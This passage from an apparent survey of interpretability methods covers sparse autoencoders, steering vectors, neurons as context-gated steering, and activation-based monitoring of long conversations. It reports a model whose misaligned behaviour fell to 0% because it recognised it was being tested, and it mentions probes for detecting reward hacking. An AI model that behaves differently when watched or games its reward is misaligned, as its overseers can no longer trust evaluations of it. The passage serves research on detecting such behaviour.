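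Peng and colleagues suggest that SAEs do worse because reconstruction discards information. An SAE computes its code from the activation, so the code can't contain anything the activation lacks. That alone doesn't prove an SAE will do worse, because a classifier with few examples can do better with less information if what remains is easier to use. Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments were needed to show that this doesn't happen here. Losing information also limits discovery, since nobody can find a concept in a code that no longer contains it.

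Some studies report better results for SAE classifiers. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and found that such results depend heavily on the choice of baseline. For example, Gallifant and colleagues compared their SAE classifiers with classifiers that used only the last token's activation. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the ordinary classifier combine activations from the whole text, the apparent advantage of SAE codes combined in the same way shrank, because part of it had come from using more of the text. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that this may not explain the whole disagreement, because both studies looked at combining tokens and they differed in other ways.

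For concepts that change with context, it matters more whether a detector still works on unfamiliar kinds of text. SAE classifiers mostly did not do better there, although the Google DeepMind team had predicted they would because people could see which latents the classifiers relied on.

Korznikov and colleagues question the tests themselves. They compared ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with versions whose directions or encoders were partly or wholly random.

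| Test | Partly random SAE | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| How well labels predict when a latent is active | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

They conclude that an SAE can score well on these tests without having found meaningful features. The partly random SAEs still learned a great deal, though, so their scores don't show that random features are nearly as good as learned ones. One version kept each direction within 37 degrees of its random starting point, but its encoder was free to learn when each latent should be active, which is what the first two tests measure. The directions could also move much closer to a feature. If a direction starts out perpendicular to a feature and turns 37 degrees towards it, its cosine similarity with the feature rises from 0 to 0.6.

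The results still weaken the case for using such scores to show that a dictionary matches the model. If each latent corresponded to one of the model's features, tying its direction to a random direction should have lowered the scores more. An SAE can be a decent detector even if its latents don't correspond to the model's features.

### Steering

In AxBench's steering test, the model had to answer an ordinary request, such as a question about where to go today, while working in a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another language model judged whether the answer was fluent, answered the request and included the concept. To steer with an SAE, Wu and Arora strengthened the latent that best detected the concept. Prompting and fine-tuning both worked better. Peng and colleagues point out that chat models are trained heavily to follow instructions, and "mention the Golden Gate Bridge" is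 an easy one.

The SAE would probably have looked better if its latents had been chosen differently. A latent that detects a concept well may have little effect on what the model says about it. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic described two latents that both seemed to represent green, judging by the texts that activated them and the words they promoted. When the model was asked for the colour of grass in one word, suppressing the first latent changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second did nothing. The second latent fed into later latents about colour codes. When the model was asked for the code for green, suppressing the second latent changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

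The researchers then made ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents, only one of which steered the model on a given prompt, and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the latents in each group. On a scale where 0 means always ranking the right one first and guessing gives 0.5, Claude scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each latent, and 0.355 when it also saw the words each latent promoted and the later latents it fed into. Ten groups aren't many, but the first score suggests that the usual way of labelling latents is a very poor guide to which of them will steer. A single label can also mislead when the context changes, as with the colour-code latent, whose effect depended on the question.

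Lamsiyah and colleagues also report a large gap on CLaS-Bench, a newer benchmark that tests whether steering can make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language and stay on topic. A direction computed by subtracting one average activation from another scored 84.5, while the same calculation with SAE codes scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, 20 and 25, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

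SAE steering can also do damage that has nothing to do with the chosen latent. If z is the original code and z′ the edited one, researchers can replace the activation h with the SAE's reconstruction from z′, or they can add only the difference:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Replacing h removes everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, and that loss may change the model's answer. Adding the difference keeps what the SAE failed to reconstruct, and it also worked better in the rhyme experiment with NLAs.

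The most practical example of steering comes from Anthropic's safety testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, because the model often recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The Google DeepMind team notes that the best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and that SAEs did no better.

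We can't tell what a direction means just from successfully steering a model with it. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) uses a single vector to steer a model towards four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, depending on how strongly the vector is applied. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards a different task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated one. If directions always stood for concepts, applying a vector more strongly should produce more of the same concept, and adding two vectors should produce both concepts.

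Hewitt searched for these vectors by training them, so they prove that such vectors exist but don't show how common they are. A direction from an SAE or from a difference of averages might behave better, but Hewitt replies that nobody has given a good reason to call those directions more natural. That is a fair challenge, so researchers should test a vector at the strength and in the contexts they plan to use. For example, the truth vector whose effect reversed after the chakra conversation would have passed a test that covered only the start.

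### Neurons as steering vectors that context switches on

Ordinary steering adds the same vector d at the same strength α to every activation. Another option is to fix the vector and let the activation determine its strength:

h′ = h + (s · h)d

Here s is a second vector that determines when to push. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had arrived at a special case of this. Astra had been asked to make a small Qwen model better at mathematics. The model tended to get stuck in loops, so Astra built a direction for looping and edited the model's weights to make the push along this direction depend on the current activation. Training s, with d unchanged, improved the results further.

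Language models already contain many units that work like this. Between attention layers, a transformer has layers of neurons called MLPs, and each neuron i adds a_i w_i to the activation. The vector w_i is part of the model's weights, so it is the same for every text. In many current models, the strength is

a_i = SiLU(g_i · h) × (u_i · h)

where g_i and u_i are also fixed, and SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. If the two dot products are 3 and 2, the neuron adds about 5.7 times w_i. If they are 3 and −2, it subtracts the same amount. If they are −3 and 2, the gate is nearly closed and the neuron contributes only −0.28 times w_i. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector".

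Some neurons depend on distant context. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) studied attention heads in GPT-2 small that spread their attention widely. An attention head divides each token's weight by a total over all the tokens it can attend to. For these heads, the total hardly varies within a given kind of text, so researchers can estimate it once from a sample and treat it as constant. The calculation then reduces to a simple sum over the preceding words. The study used this approximation to find first-layer neurons that respond to properties of the surrounding text, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English.

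Researchers had mostly given up on interpreting individual neurons because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things. One, for example, seemed to respond to citations, HTTP requests and Korean text. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata recalls that Bricken and colleagues rated the interpretability of neurons in their small model and found a median score of 0 out of 14. From a preliminary audit of the much larger Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main role when strongly positive or strongly negative, and another 7% have two related roles.

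Better models and better tools may account for much of this change, but some of it depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone could call this one job that grew, or two jobs. Rosch and Mervis would probably have recognised it as a family resemblance, in which neighbouring members have something in common but no single property belongs to all of them.

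A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer numbers. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons, and another model used these to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the team switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activity with what the description predicted, they undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could undo.

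The 95% figure comes from an easy test. Most random passages have nothing to do with Colorado, so even a vague description can pick out the ones that activate a Colorado neuron. The test doesn't show whether the description could separate that neuron from a similar one. McCann made the same complaint about SAE labels. The 73% figure is more convincing because it depends on getting the activation strength right at each token. Arora, Wu and colleagues also report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAEs.

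*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used the Jacobian lens to label neurons' outputs and examine whether each output means the same thing everywhere. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. When outputs were moved to other layers, their meaning stayed roughly the same across most of those layers. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. The neuron responds to seemingly unrelated inputs, but its output gets the same label in both cases. However, the lens labels outputs with words, so it would probably miss a difference between two Johns.

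Neurons worked reasonably well as tools. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons for a task by reading their labels, without any further training. These neurons detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than trained classifiers. They steered about as well as trained methods. A researcher with labelled examples will therefore usually do better by training a detector, but one without them can still get reasonable results from vectors the model already has. However, neurons describe only what one layer adds to the activation, which also contains what attention and earlier layers have added.

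### Monitoring a long conversation

Monitoring is detection repeated thousands of times while the context keeps changing. A detector that wrongly raises the alarm on one token in a thousand will produce about ten false alarms over a conversation of 10,000 tokens. A monitor therefore has to combine its readings, and those readings must mean the same thing throughout the conversation.

Simple probes need the least compute, only one dot product per token. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task) in real time. But a probe can go wrong without any visible sign, as the truth probe that reversed during a conversation shows. The best protection is to train and test probes on many kinds of long conversations, including some in which the model role-plays.

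Dictionaries that take context into account seem well suited to monitoring because their codes change slowly or describe a whole turn, but tests of them have mostly measured whether the codes cluster by event, speaker or subject. A monitor has to catch rare behaviour without too many false alarms, and good clusters don't guarantee that. Slow or averaged codes can also miss a sudden change, such as a model deleting a file after 200 harmless tokens.

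Free text has become more important at Anthropic. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why the company's interpretability team has moved from its long-term aim of fully explaining how models work to research that can help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey gives Claude Mythos 5.2 as an example, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors who read only a model's words will miss more and more, so they need to look at activations too.

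The team has found it hard to fully explain a model's mechanisms, but more feasible to translate activations into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translations, although Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This limit is sensible because NLAs make many false claims. If each turn's description has a 1% chance of wrongly mentioning deception, a 200-turn conversation has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. Requiring the claim to appear in two consecutive turns would cut this to about 2% if the errors were independent, but they probably aren't, because an NLA's false claims tend to follow the theme of the text. In a conversation about spies, for example, its descriptions might wrongly mention deception in many consecutive turns.

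A text monitor is more useful for suggesting what to check with other methods, as NLAs did when Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian. The evidence for every type of monitor is still limited. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute warns that the efficacy and limits of many techniques are poorly understood.

### A list that can be counted or a description that can fit anything

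The methods also differ in how much work they take and how easily people can compare their results.

| Method | What researchers need first | Work for each activation | How to compare two texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Labelled examples of the concept | One dot product | Compare the scores |
| Neurons | Labels for the model's own neurons | Almost none, as the model computes them anyway | See which neurons both activate |
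| SAE | A trained dictionary, with labels | One pass through a small encoder | See which latents both activate |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | A dictionary trained on whole texts | Attention to earlier activations as well as the encoder | Compare the predictable and novel codes separately |
| NLA | Two trained copies of the language model | Up to 500 tokens of writing | Have a person or a model judge whether two descriptions agree |

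With a fixed list, anyone can count how often an entry is active in a million texts and see whether that changes after further training. With free text, if one description is "the user is annoyed" and another is "the reader sounds impatient", someone has to decide whether these are the same finding, and might decide differently next time. Counts from an SAE's list are comparable only if everyone uses the same SAE, because another training run would produce a partly different list. A model's neurons are the same for everyone who has its weights.

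Counting also helps to rule out coincidences. Suppose a researcher tests whether any of 16,000 latents predicts which headlines people click on, and accepts results that chance would produce 5% of the time. About 800 latents will pass even if none of them is related to clicks. Because the researcher knows how many latents were tested, they can correct for this by dividing 5% by 16,000. The new threshold of about 3 in a million keeps the chance of even one false result below 5%. This correction isn't available for free text, because nobody can count the descriptions a language model might have written.

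It is also too easy to find a flexible description that fits a set of examples. Without a story to guide them, Barsalou's students came up with nearly six different categories between them for each ad hoc set. A language model describing a set of texts or activations can also give several different answers, each of which may sound right. The labels on a fixed list have this problem too, because a person or a model writes them after looking at examples. The remedy in both cases is to write the description from some of the examples and then use it to predict the rest, including near misses that a looser description would wrongly include.
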